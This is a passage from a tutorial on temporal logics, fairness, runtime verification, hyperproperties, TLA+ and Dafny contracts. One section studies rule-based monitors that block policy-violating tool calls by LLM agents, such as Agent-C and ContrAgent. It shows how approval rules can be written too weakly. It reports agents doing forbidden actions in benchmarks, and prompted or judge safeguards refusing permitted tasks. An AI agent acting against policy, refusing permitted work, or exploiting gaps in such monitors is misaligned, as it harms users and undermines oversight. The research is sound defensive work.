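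The usual assumptions concern actions, such as "client 1 releases the resource". An action is possible, or "enabled", in a state if the program can take it there. van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, define two forms of fairness, given here in LTL with e for "the action is possible" and a for "the action occurs":

| Assumption | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak fairness | If the action is possible at every step from some point on, it occurs infinitely often | F G e → G F a |
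| Strong fairness | If the action is possible infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often | G F e → G F a |

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an action that is possible at every step from some point on is possible infinitely often. To check a requirement under either assumption, an engineer can give the model checker the formula "assumption → requirement", so traces that break the assumption don't count as violations.

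Weak fairness is enough for the corrected arbiter to satisfy G(r2 → F g2). Client 1 can release the resource at any step while holding it, so a trace in which client 1 holds the resource forever is not weakly fair. The model satisfies the formula once that trace is excluded.

A simple lock needs more than weak fairness. Suppose the clients have no arbiter and share a variable that is either "free" or "taken". A client waits until the variable is free and then takes it, in a single step. Lamport shows that under weak fairness one client can starve. Client 2 can take the lock only when client 1 doesn't have it, so if client 1 keeps retaking it, client 2's action is possible infinitely often but never continuously. Strong fairness rules this trace out.

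Someone still has to ensure strong fairness, for instance by building the lock with a queue. Van Glabbeek and Höfner distinguish two uses of fairness. In a specification, it is an instruction to whoever builds the system. In a proof about an existing system, it is an assumption, so the result holds only if the system behaves fairly, and otherwise "all bets are off".

### How a fairness assumption hides starvation

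The faulty arbiter serves client 2 only when client 1 pauses, so client 2 starves in the trace that alternates forever between Waiting and Serving 1.

Suppose the engineer assumes strong fairness for the step from Serving 1 to Serving 2. In the starving trace, the arbiter is in Serving 1 infinitely often, so the step is possible infinitely often, but the arbiter never takes it. The trace is therefore unfair, and the model checker excludes it. Client 2 could starve only in this way, so the model checker now reports that the faulty arbiter satisfies G(r2 → F g2).

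The arbiter has not changed, and a client with an endless supply of print jobs will still shut client 2 out. Assuming strong fairness here means assuming that client 1 pauses from time to time, but nothing in the arbiter makes it pause. Under weak fairness the model checker still finds the bug, because the step to Serving 2 is impossible whenever the arbiter is in Waiting. It therefore makes sense to try weak fairness first and, if the property holds only under strong fairness, to ask which part of the real system guarantees that assumption.

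An assumption can also hide a deadlock. In one of Lamport's examples, two clients share a resource using flags. Each client raises its flag, waits until the other's flag is down, uses the resource and then lowers its own flag. The clients never use the resource at the same time, but if both raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever.

Now assume that whenever a client can take a step, it eventually takes one. Suppose client 1 has raised its flag and client 2 has not. Client 1 can go ahead, so the assumption requires it to do so eventually. If client 2 raised its flag then, client 1 would never move again. The assumption therefore forbids client 2 from raising its flag, although the program allows it. The analysis then misses the deadlock, and the proof that both clients keep getting the resource succeeds. Weak fairness would not hide the deadlock, because it requires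 a step only if the step stays possible.

*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives a test for such assumptions called machine closure, which requires every finite run that the program allows to have a continuation that satisfies both the program and the assumption. The assumption about the flags fails because the deadlocked run has no such continuation. Weak and strong fairness always pass when they concern the program's own actions. Strong fairness therefore passes even for the faulty arbiter, since client 1 could still pause after any finite run. The test detects an assumption that forbids individual steps of the program, but not one that is false of the clients.

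van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, argues that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default, including weak ones. Bart is waiting at a bar with no queue, and the staff keep serving other people. They could serve Bart next at any moment, so even weak fairness implies that Bart eventually gets a beer, but in a real bar he might not. Van Glabbeek accepts exceptions. A protocol that resends lost messages cannot work if the channel loses every message, so anyone who wants to check the protocol's logic has to assume that some get through.

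The usual defence of fairness is probabilistic. If Bart has the same positive chance of being served in every round, he is eventually served with probability 1. Van Glabbeek replies that the model contains no probabilities and that the real ones may shrink. If Bart's chances in successive rounds are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, his chance of ever getting a beer is below one half. A referee objected that if the chances change, the system has moved to a different state, which the model should show. Van Glabbeek answers that a choice in a model often stands for causes that the modeller doesn't know or has left out. This answer is convincing for the faulty arbiter, because client 1's pauses depend on its workload, which the model does not include.

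Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose a weaker assumption called justness. If an action is possible, then either it or an action that interferes with it eventually occurs. Under this assumption, two clients with separate printers cannot stop each other from printing. Bart might still never be served, because serving someone else interferes with serving him. The engineer has to decide which actions interfere with which, and that requires knowledge of the real system.

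Whether a program satisfies a liveness property can also depend on the hardware. *Analysing Mutual Exclusion using Process Algebra with Signals* (2017) examines Peterson's algorithm, which lets two processes share a resource by reading and writing common variables. If a process can write to a variable while the other is reading it, justness is enough to prove that neither process starves. If the memory makes writes wait for reads, one process may read the variable repeatedly and prevent the other from ever requesting the resource. Assuming strong fairness would hide this difference, because any write that is repeatedly possible would eventually succeed.

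## Checking temporal rules while a program runs

Model checking covers every run of a program before anyone uses it, but someone must first build a model with finitely many states. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes such advance verification as currently impractical for whole systems that contain a large language model. These include AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or delete a file.

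In runtime verification, a separate program called the monitor reads a run as it happens and evaluates the formula on the states so far. This requires no model of the program being checked. LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but the monitor has to work with a finite prefix.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse LTL₃, a version of LTL that Bauer and colleagues designed for this situation. Given a prefix and a formula, the verdict is:

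- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula
- violated, if no infinite continuation satisfies it
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, because later states only narrow down the possible continuations. The arbiter's formulas behave quite differently under this definition:

| Formula | Final verdicts it can get | When |
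|---|---|---|
| G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) | violated | at the first double grant |
| F g1 | satisfied | at client 1's first grant |
| ¬g2 U g1 | satisfied or violated | when either client first gets the resource |
| G(r1 → F g1) | none | never |

The rule against double grants is a safety property, so every violation has a bad prefix, and the monitor can report the violation at the end of that prefix. The monitor can never report that the rule is satisfied, only that it has not been violated so far, because a double grant could still occur.

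The monitor can never reach a verdict on the response rule G(r1 → F g1). The rule is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefix and the monitor cannot report a violation. The monitor also cannot report that the rule is satisfied, because client 1 could still make a request that is never granted. If a five-step deadline replaces "eventually", the monitor can report a violation as soon as the deadline passes without a grant.

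A monitor can't work out the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Every trace satisfies F g1 ∨ F ¬g1, so the verdict is "satisfied" before the run begins, although both halves are still undecided. The halves of F g1 ∨ F g2 are also undecided before the run begins, but so is the whole formula. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes a construction that avoids this problem by turning the whole formula into a finite-state machine, which outputs one of the three verdicts after each state.

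### Monitorable properties

A property is monitorable if watching a run can settle whether the run satisfies it. Researchers have made this precise in several ways, which Amjad and colleagues compare:

- Weak monitorability requires at least one finite prefix with a final verdict.
- Bauer and colleagues require that every finite prefix can still be extended to one with a final verdict.
- Strong monitorability requires every trace to reach a final verdict after finitely many steps.

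The formula G(r1 → F g1) fails all three tests. The weak test is too permissive, however. For example, X g2 ∨ G F g1 is true if client 2 has the resource at position 1 or if client 1 gets it infinitely often. The formula is weakly monitorable because a grant to client 2 at position 1 makes it true. Without that grant, no later event can produce a verdict, so there is no reason to keep monitoring.

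Bauer's definition excludes this formula but includes every safety property. If every continuation of a run's prefix satisfies the property, the verdict is already "satisfied". Otherwise some continuation violates it, and a violation of a safety property always shows up after finitely many further steps. The strong test would exclude even the rule against double grants, because a correct run never gets a final verdict.

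### Runs that end

An agent's session with a customer ends, and a variant of LTL called finite-trace LTL, or LTLf, evaluates formulas on the complete session. The operators keep their meanings, but the session has a last position, n. F φ requires φ at some position from the current one up to n, and G φ requires it at all of them. X φ is false at n because there is no next position.

In LTLf, G(r1 → F g1) is always either true or false once the session is over. It is false if client 1 made a request and got no grant at that position or later. Some other formulas change their meaning. Over infinite traces, G F g1 means that client 1 gets the resource infinitely often, but in LTLf both it and F G g1 mean only that client 1 has the resource at the last position. A session in which the arbiter serves client 1 a thousand times and then finishes idle violates both formulas.

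Amjad and colleagues advise against using LTLf to judge a system that is still running, because only the observation is finite, not the behaviour. For sessions that will end, monitors often replace "undecided" with "provisionally true" or "provisionally false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the session stopped now. An unanswered request is then a provisional violation, which becomes final if the session ends without a grant.

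### No deletion without an earlier approval

Suppose an agent may delete files, and its owner wants no deletion without an earlier approval. Let d mean "the agent deletes a file at this step" and a mean "the user approves a deletion at this step". With the past operator O ("once"), the rule is:

G(d → O a)

This is a safety property, whose shortest bad prefixes end with a deletion that no approval precedes. To evaluate it, the monitor doesn't need to store the run. O a is true at a position if a is true there or if O a was true at the previous position, so a single bit is enough. The bit starts at 0, and at each step the monitor does two things:

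1. If a is true, it sets the bit to 1.
2. If d is true and the bit is 0, it reports a violation.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, apply a rule of this form to recorded agent runs. One run consists of the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete, and they count confirm_for_deletion as the approval. Here is that run with a second deletion added at the end:

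| Position | Call | Bit afterwards | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | search_db | 0 | no |
| 1 | read | 0 | no |
| 2 | confirm_for_deletion | 1 | no |
| 3 | delete | 1 | no |
| 4 | delete | 1 | no |

The monitor would report the deletion at position 3 if there were no approval at position 2. The approval sets the bit to 1 and nothing sets it back to 0, so the monitor accepts both deletions and any later ones. The formula matches the English sentence word for word, but the owner probably wanted to be asked before each deletion.

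To require a fresh approval, the formula has to look at what has happened since the approval. This takes the "since" operator S and one more past operator, Y ("previous"). Y φ is true at a position if there is a previous position and φ is true there. The corrected rule is:

G(d → Y(¬d S a))

Each time the agent deletes a file, an approval must have come at an earlier step, with no other deletion in between. The Y is necessary because ¬d S a requires d to be false at the current position, unless the approval comes at that same step. Without Y, the rule would also reject the deletion at position 3.

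One bit is still enough, but now a deletion uses up the approval:

1. If d is true and the bit is 0, the monitor reports a violation.
2. If d is true, it sets the bit to 0.
3. If a is true, it sets the bit to 1.

On the same run, the bit is 1 after position 2 and 0 after position 3, so the monitor reports the deletion at position 4.

The corrected rule still has two limits. If the user approves two deletions in a row and the agent then carries them out, the monitor reports the second deletion as a violation, because a single bit can't record two pending approvals. An approval meant for one file also permits the deletion of another. Both problems disappear if each approval and deletion specifies its file and the monitor keeps one bit per file. Kekatos and colleagues use a richer temporal logic that can express such rules.

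### Agent-C: checking a call before it runs

A monitor that reads only completed steps reports an unapproved deletion after the file is gone. But an agent's model writes each tool call as text, which other software then executes, so a checker can add the proposed call to the trace and evaluate the rules before the call runs.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is one system that restricts tool calls in this way. Each of its rules names a triggering event, conditions to test and an action to take, such as rejecting the call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules are explicitly about order:

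| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that meets φ comes after some call to Q that meets ψ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that meets φ comes before some call to Q that meets ψ |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | the run contains a call to P that meets φ and a later call to Q that meets ψ |
| Forall(P, φ) | every call to P meets φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | some call to P meets φ |

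The conditions can refer to the calls' arguments and to stored data, such as who owns an order. In a Before rule, they can also refer to the earlier call's output. The rule Before(delete(x), true, approve(y), x = y) has the same form as the uncorrected deletion rule, but applies to each file separately.

When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the new call, into first-order logic. A solver then determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, which corresponds to the verdict "violated", Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. An After rule can remain open during the session, so Agent-C runs another check when the model tries to finish.

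Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy. In the table, "clean" is the percentage of tasks without a policy violation, and "completed" is the percentage of tasks the agent finished without a violation.

| Model and safeguard | Retail, clean | Retail, completed | Airline, clean | Airline, completed |
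|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Agent-C's scores of 100 are expected, since it executes no call that breaks its rules. The completion figures are more informative, because a safeguard could prevent violations by blocking nearly everything. Agent-C raised completion in every comparison with an unguarded model, by a lot for Qwen and by between 1.5 and 5 points for the two commercial models. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen. AgentSpec's results depend on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote its rules, and they report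 that it cannot express conditions on stored data.

In 17 added retail tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the forbidden thing in five of them without a safeguard and in none with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, the checking increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

### Contracts over whole sessions

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) writes its rules directly in LTLf. Its system, ContrAgent, extends the idea of a contract from one function to a whole session. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment (for example, that a policy service supplies valid information) and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. The atomic propositions are tests such as "this call is a refund", "the amount is at most 42 dollars" or "the agent has made at most two transfers".

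ContrAgent treats each formula as a finite automaton and advances it by one step per call, so the computation needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the session. It checks a proposed call before execution and blocks it if the call would violate a rule in a way that no later call could repair. The agent gets a message that identifies the rule and may suggest what to do first. No single call can violate a rule such as "a confirmation must follow every refund", so ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmation at the end of the session and records a failure if it never comes. The same automata can score recorded runs.

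The live test ran Google's gemini-2.5-flash as the agent on 40 tasks from each of SOPBench's seven customer-service domains. Each domain has explicit procedures, which permit some tasks and forbid others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
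| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Prompting and the judging model were safe largely because they also refused permitted tasks. With ten or more constraints in the procedure, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Completion with ContrAgent fell to 68%, since a rule checker can't make the agent more capable.

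### Who writes the rules

ContrAgent did less well on recorded SOPBench runs, where its rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models. Correcting the most influential atomic proposition raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to rules that nobody had written. The rules caught 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs from gemini-2.5-flash, the model in the live test. If they had caught the same share in the live test, ContrAgent would have blocked about 69% of the forbidden tasks, even counting those the agent got right unaided. The 98% figure may therefore not hold for other runs.

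A rule's formula can also be weaker than its description. One of ContrAgent's example rules is meant to require a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. Its formula amounts to ¬send W confirm, which has no term for reading and which one confirmation satisfies for the rest of the session, as one approval did in the deletion example. The formula G(read → X(¬send W confirm)) would be closer to the description.

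Language models can write such rules, but their output needs the same scrutiny. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules scored the same as the handwritten ones, with 100% of tasks clean and 42.1% completed. The paper prints both versions of the rule for looking up a customer's details. The handwritten rule requires the details to belong to the customer the agent has identified. The model's rule has a wildcard there, so it requires only that the agent has identified some customer. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct, and the benchmark scores don't reflect the difference.

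The choice of rules can also decide the result of an evaluation. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues counted how often an agent succeeded four times out of four without breaking any of 37 rules. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains, mainly because it put text for the user and a tool call in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. Whether the 0% score makes Claude 3.7 unreliable depends on how much the rule matters, which the formula does not specify.

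### What the recorded events mean

In the deletion rule, a should be true exactly when the user approves something, but recorded runs often contain no such event. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approval in any of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its users send a single message at the start, so they cannot approve anything later. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore flags every risky action. Five such rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

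Users can reply to the agent in τ-bench, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations they gave permission before the agent changed any data. But they gave it in ordinary sentences, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval. For their own tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record that the user has agreed. A rule that requires this call before a cancellation guarantees that the agent made the call, but not that the customer agreed, because the rule doesn't check the agent's reading of the conversation.

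Kekatos and colleagues recognise approvals by words in tool names. An early version of their list included "ack", for "acknowledge", which wrongly matched tools for the messaging service Slack. A harder case is a run with confirm_for_deletion, which the approval rule accepts because the tool's name contains "confirm". The run comes from a collection of attacks in which the last call is the harmful one. Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software should record twelve facts about every event, including who acted, on which object and under which approval.

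## What other specification languages can express

An LTL formula applies to each trace separately, so whether a trace is acceptable cannot depend on what else the program might have done. LTL therefore cannot express requirements about possibility, such as "the printer can always become free again", or about secrecy, which involves comparing one run with another. LTL also has no clock, and its yes-or-no propositions cannot describe a list of arbitrary length. Other specification languages cover these cases, but their specifications are often harder to check.

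### What remains possible

Suppose client 1 has the printer. In a working program, client 1 can keep the printer or release it at any step, and the printer stays free once released. In a faulty program, client 1 can never release it. Only the working program meets the requirement that the printer can always become free.

In his lecture slides on model checking, Mike Gordon uses two models of this shape to show that LTL cannot express the requirement. The faulty program has a single trace, in which client 1 keeps the printer forever. The working program also has that trace, because client 1 might never choose to release the printer. Any LTL formula that holds for all the working program's traces therefore also holds for the faulty program.

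Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it by adding two symbols for paths, which are the possible continuations from a state. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". Each temporal operator must have one of them directly in front. If "free" stands for ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2, the requirement is:

AG EF free

The CTL formula AG EF free holds if, from every reachable state, some path leads to a state in which nobody has the printer. The LTL formula G F free is stronger because it requires the printer to become free again and again. It fails if a client can hold the printer forever, unless the engineer adds a fairness assumption that rules this out. AG EF free needs no such assumption, but it can hold even if a client that could release the printer never does.

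CTL formulas such as AG EF g1 are useful for checking fairness assumptions. In Lamport's example with the flags, an overly strong fairness assumption hid a deadlock. When AG EF g1 is checked without any fairness assumption, it is false of that program, because no path leads from the deadlock to a grant.

To find the states that satisfy EF free, the model checker first marks every state where the printer is free. It then marks every state with a marked successor, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. AG EF free is true if all reachable states end up marked.

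Unlike LTL, CTL cannot express F G p, which requires p to hold permanently from some point on. In Gordon's example, a program starts with p true and may wait forever. If it stops waiting, it makes p false for one step and then keeps it true forever. Every run satisfies F G p, including the one that waits forever. The obvious CTL translation, AF AG p, is false because the program could still make p false while it waits, so the run that waits forever never reaches a state from which p is certain to stay true. CTL cannot express strong fairness either, so CTL model checkers build fairness into the search. A larger logic, CTL*, includes both LTL and CTL.

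### Deadlines and measured signals

The five-step deadline in the section on safety counted steps, which is not much use to someone who wants a page within five seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) gives each state in a trace a time stamp and attaches time intervals to the operators. *MightyPPL* (2025), which presents a checking tool, gives the example that an acknowledgement must follow each request within 5 seconds. For the arbiter this is:

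G(r1 → F[0,5] g1)

Papers differ on what F covers. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Srivathsan and Vishwanath, 2026) uses a strict version that covers only later positions, so a grant at the same position as the request does not count, although it does in the LTL of the earlier sections. An engineer who copies the formula into a tool has to check which version the tool uses.

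Exact times make MTL much harder to analyse. No algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether some infinite trace satisfies it. The difficulty comes from single-point intervals, as in G(r1 → F[5,5] g1), which requires a grant exactly five seconds after each request. A checker would have to store the time of every request in the last five seconds, and there is no limit on how many there could be. With the interval [0,5], one grant satisfies all the waiting requests, so the checker needs to store only the time of the oldest one.

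Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) therefore excludes single-point intervals, which makes the problem decidable, though solving it may take memory exponential in the length of the formula. Srivathsan and Vishwanath's procedure works along the trace with a list of obligations. Each obligation records a subformula, its age and, for "until" formulas with a time limit, a guess at how long remains before the awaited event. Their rules for merging and dropping redundant obligations keep the list below a fixed size for any given MITL formula. Plain MITL cannot count events. *MightyPPL* handles an extension that can, which allows requirements such as "p must occur at least twice within the next 10 time units".

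Signal temporal logic (STL) adds comparisons between measured quantities and numbers. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example about a signal x in a circuit. Its size must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, the size must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

G(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)))

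The arrow before "trigger" marks the moment it switches on. The drop may take 600 units and the quiet period lasts another 300, so checking the formula may require a recording that continues for 900 units after the trigger. Maler and Ničković check such formulas on simulated runs with a tool called AMT. This finds faults but doesn't prove that other runs are free of them, and simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit can take hours or days.

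### Secrecy as a comparison of runs

Suppose a program receives a secret bit and prints a public one. A program that always prints 0 reveals nothing about the secret, and neither does one that always prints 1. A program that prints the secret has two traces, one for each value of the bit. The always-0 program can also produce the first, and the always-1 program can also produce the second. An LTL formula that accepts both harmless programs therefore accepts both traces, so it also accepts the program that leaks the secret.

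*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a program's whole set of traces. Its main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets do not affect what other users observe. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. A monitor that sees only one run cannot check either requirement.

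Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL to HyperLTL, which has variables for traces. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives this formula for a program with a public input l and a public output o:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

For any two traces π and π′, if the public inputs agree, the public outputs must agree at every position. The formula omits the secret input, so it may differ between the traces but must not change the public output. This version of secrecy is called observational determinism.

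The part before the arrow has no G, so it compares the public inputs only at position 0. That suits a program that reads its input once. The arbiter receives requests throughout its run. If client 1's requests are secret and client 2's are public, Finkbeiner's formula would require client 2 to get the same grants whether it asks for the printer at step 3 or never. A version for the arbiter is:

∀π. ∀π′. (g2_π ↔ g2_π′) W ¬(r2_π ↔ r2_π′)

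Client 2's grants must now be the same in any two runs until its own requests first differ. An arbiter that serves clients on demand violates this requirement, because client 2 waits longer when client 1 is printing, and the delay reveals that client 1 is printing. An arbiter that reserves even steps for client 1 and odd steps for client 2 satisfies it, but leaves the printer idle whenever the client whose turn it is has nothing to print.

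The right formula depends on what an observer can see and on what the program has to reveal. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that counts down from a secret number. It satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who can time it learns roughly how large the number was. Observational determinism is too strict for a password checker, which must reveal whether a guess was right. They solve this by comparing only runs that give the same answer.

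To check a formula about all pairs of traces, a model checker can run two copies of the program side by side and treat them as one larger program. This method, called self-composition, turns an arbiter with 16 states into a program with up to 256. Schneider, in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, describes using it with engineers' existing design-checking tools. Formulas that mix "for every trace" with "there is a trace" are harder to check. According to Finkbeiner, each switch between the two adds another exponential to the complexity, though many useful policies need at most one switch.

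### TLA+: a specification as a machine

All the specifications so far list properties, which leaves the writer unsure whether the list is complete. In the early 1980s, Lamport watched colleagues spend days specifying a simple queue, arguing over whether their properties were sufficient. In Lamport's language TLA+, which appeared in 1999, a specification instead describes an abstract machine, and any behaviour the machine can produce is acceptable.

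A small TLA+ specification of the arbiter needs one variable, "owner", which is 0 when the printer is free and otherwise gives the number of the client that has it:

- Init: owner = 0
- Next: (owner = 0 ∧ owner′ ∈ {1, 2}) ∨ (owner ≠ 0 ∧ owner′ = 0)
- Spec: Init ∧ □[Next]_owner

A primed variable stands for the variable's value after the step. Init describes the starting state. Next describes the allowed steps, in which a free printer goes to a client or a client gives it back. The sign □ is TLA+'s notation for G, and [Next]_owner means that each step either satisfies Next or leaves owner unchanged.

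The variable holds only one number, so a double grant is impossible. But Next also forbids passing the printer directly from client 1 to client 2, a step that the corrected arbiter in the section on LTL allows. Nobody asked for that restriction. The author added it unintentionally because they had to describe particular steps, and removing it requires another alternative in Next.

Every TLA+ specification allows stuttering steps, which are steps that change nothing. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, explains why by comparing a trace to a video of the system. A faster camera records the same state in several frames, but the system is the same and should still meet its specification. Suppose a specification of a clock with hours and minutes required the minute to change at every step. A clock that also shows seconds would violate that specification, because its minute changes only at every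 60th step.

As a result, counting steps no longer means anything, so a deadline needs a variable that represents time. A run may also stutter forever, so the arbiter's Spec allows runs in which nobody ever gets the printer. Excluding those runs requires a fairness condition, as in the section on liveness.

Stuttering lets us compare descriptions at different levels of detail. One specification refines another if every behaviour it allows is also a behaviour of the other. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, describes a digital clock with tape over the minutes, which leaves an hour clock. For the arbiter, a more detailed specification might keep a queue of waiting clients. A client joining the queue doesn't change the owner, so this counts as a stuttering step of the simple specification.

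In TLA+, refinement is logical implication together with substitution, as Lamport puts it in the book on concurrent programs. Suppose the simple specification of the arbiter uses a variable called "owner", but the detailed one records g1 and g2 and has no such variable. The engineer has to write an expression for "owner", such as "1 if g1 is true, otherwise 2 if g2 is true, otherwise 0", substitute it into the simple specification, and then check that the detailed specification implies the result.

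That expression is wrong because it still gives 1 when client 1 has the printer and the detailed arbiter grants it to client 2 as well. The double grant then looks like a stuttering step, and if client 2 gives up the printer first, the check doesn't catch the double grant. The expression should give a value that Spec forbids, such as 3, when g1 and g2 are both true.

A refinement preserves every LTL property of the more abstract specification, because it can only remove traces. It may not preserve possibility properties or some kinds of secrecy. For example, the faulty printer program above refines the working one. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit refines this one but leaks the secret. Refinement does preserve observational determinism, since removing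 traces cannot create a new pair that disagrees.

Engineers usually check a finite version of a TLA+ specification with the model checker TLC. A separate system, TLAPS, checks proofs that cover unlimited numbers of clients or values.

### Contracts for single functions

A function that sorts a list needs a different kind of specification. What matters is how the result relates to the input, and both can have any length. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced the notation now called a Hoare triple:

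{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For instance, {x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y > 0} is a valid triple.

Dafny is a programming language with contracts built in. A contract for sorting looks like this:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
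  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

Each "ensures" line is a postcondition. The one with "forall" requires that no number in the result be larger than a number after it. The one with "multiset" requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without it, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy the contract. Sorting works on any list, so the contract has no precondition. A binary search needs a "requires" line stating that its input is in order. When a program sorts a list and then searches it, Dafny checks that Sort's contract guarantees the list is in order, without looking at the code inside Sort.

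A Hoare triple promises nothing if the program never finishes, so computer scientists call its guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness also requires termination, meaning that the program finishes whenever P is true at the start. If "done" is true once the program has finished, the two parts in temporal form are:

- partial correctness: G(done → Q), a safety property
- termination: F done, a liveness property.

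These are the two halves of Floyd's method that Lamport generalised to programs that never stop.

### How Dafny, Verus and Lean check a contract

Dafny turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. The solver looks for an input that meets the precondition but produces a result that breaks the postcondition. If it proves that none exists, the contract holds for every input.

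Loops need help, because the solver does not know how many times a loop will run. The programmer, or an AI model, supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before and after every pass. Take a sorting method that inserts one number at a time into its place, with i numbers inserted so far. A suitable invariant is that the first i numbers are in order and the list still contains the same numbers as the input. Dafny then checks four things:

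1. The invariant is true before the loop starts, when i is 0.
2. If the invariant is true before a pass, it is true after it.
3. When the loop ends, with i equal to the length of the list, the invariant implies the postconditions.
4. The number of items left to insert falls with every pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop ends.

The last check proves termination, using the same kind of argument as the shrinking queue in a liveness proof. A check can fail even when the code is correct. The invariant may be too weak, or the solver may run out of time on a true statement, in which case somebody has to add intermediate steps.

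Verus works in much the same way for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Lahiri notes that contracts in such languages can use "ghost variables", which exist only for the proof, not in the running program. For instance, a ghost variable could record a list's original order so that the contract can refer to it later.

In Lean, the statement that a function meets its contract is a theorem, and commands called tactics automate routine steps of its proof. This usually takes more writing than Dafny, but the user can prove facts that an SMT solver would not prove by itself. Users can also write contracts as Hoare triples in Lean, and *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) does this for some of its tasks.

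### Choosing a language

| Requirement | Example | Language | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and response in every run | Every request leads to a grant | LTL | Spot, NuSMV, run-time monitors |
| Something stays possible | The printer can always become free | CTL | NuSMV |
| Deadline in clock time | A grant comes within 5 seconds | MITL | MightyL, MightyPPL, TEMPORA |
| Behaviour of a measured quantity | A signal settles after a trigger | STL | AMT |
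| Secrecy | Client 1's requests do not affect client 2's grants | HyperLTL | Self-composition with a model checker |
| Design of a concurrent or distributed system | An arbiter with a queue refines a simpler one | TLA+ | TLC, TLAPS |
| Result of one function | The output is the input in order | Contracts | Dafny, Verus, Lean |

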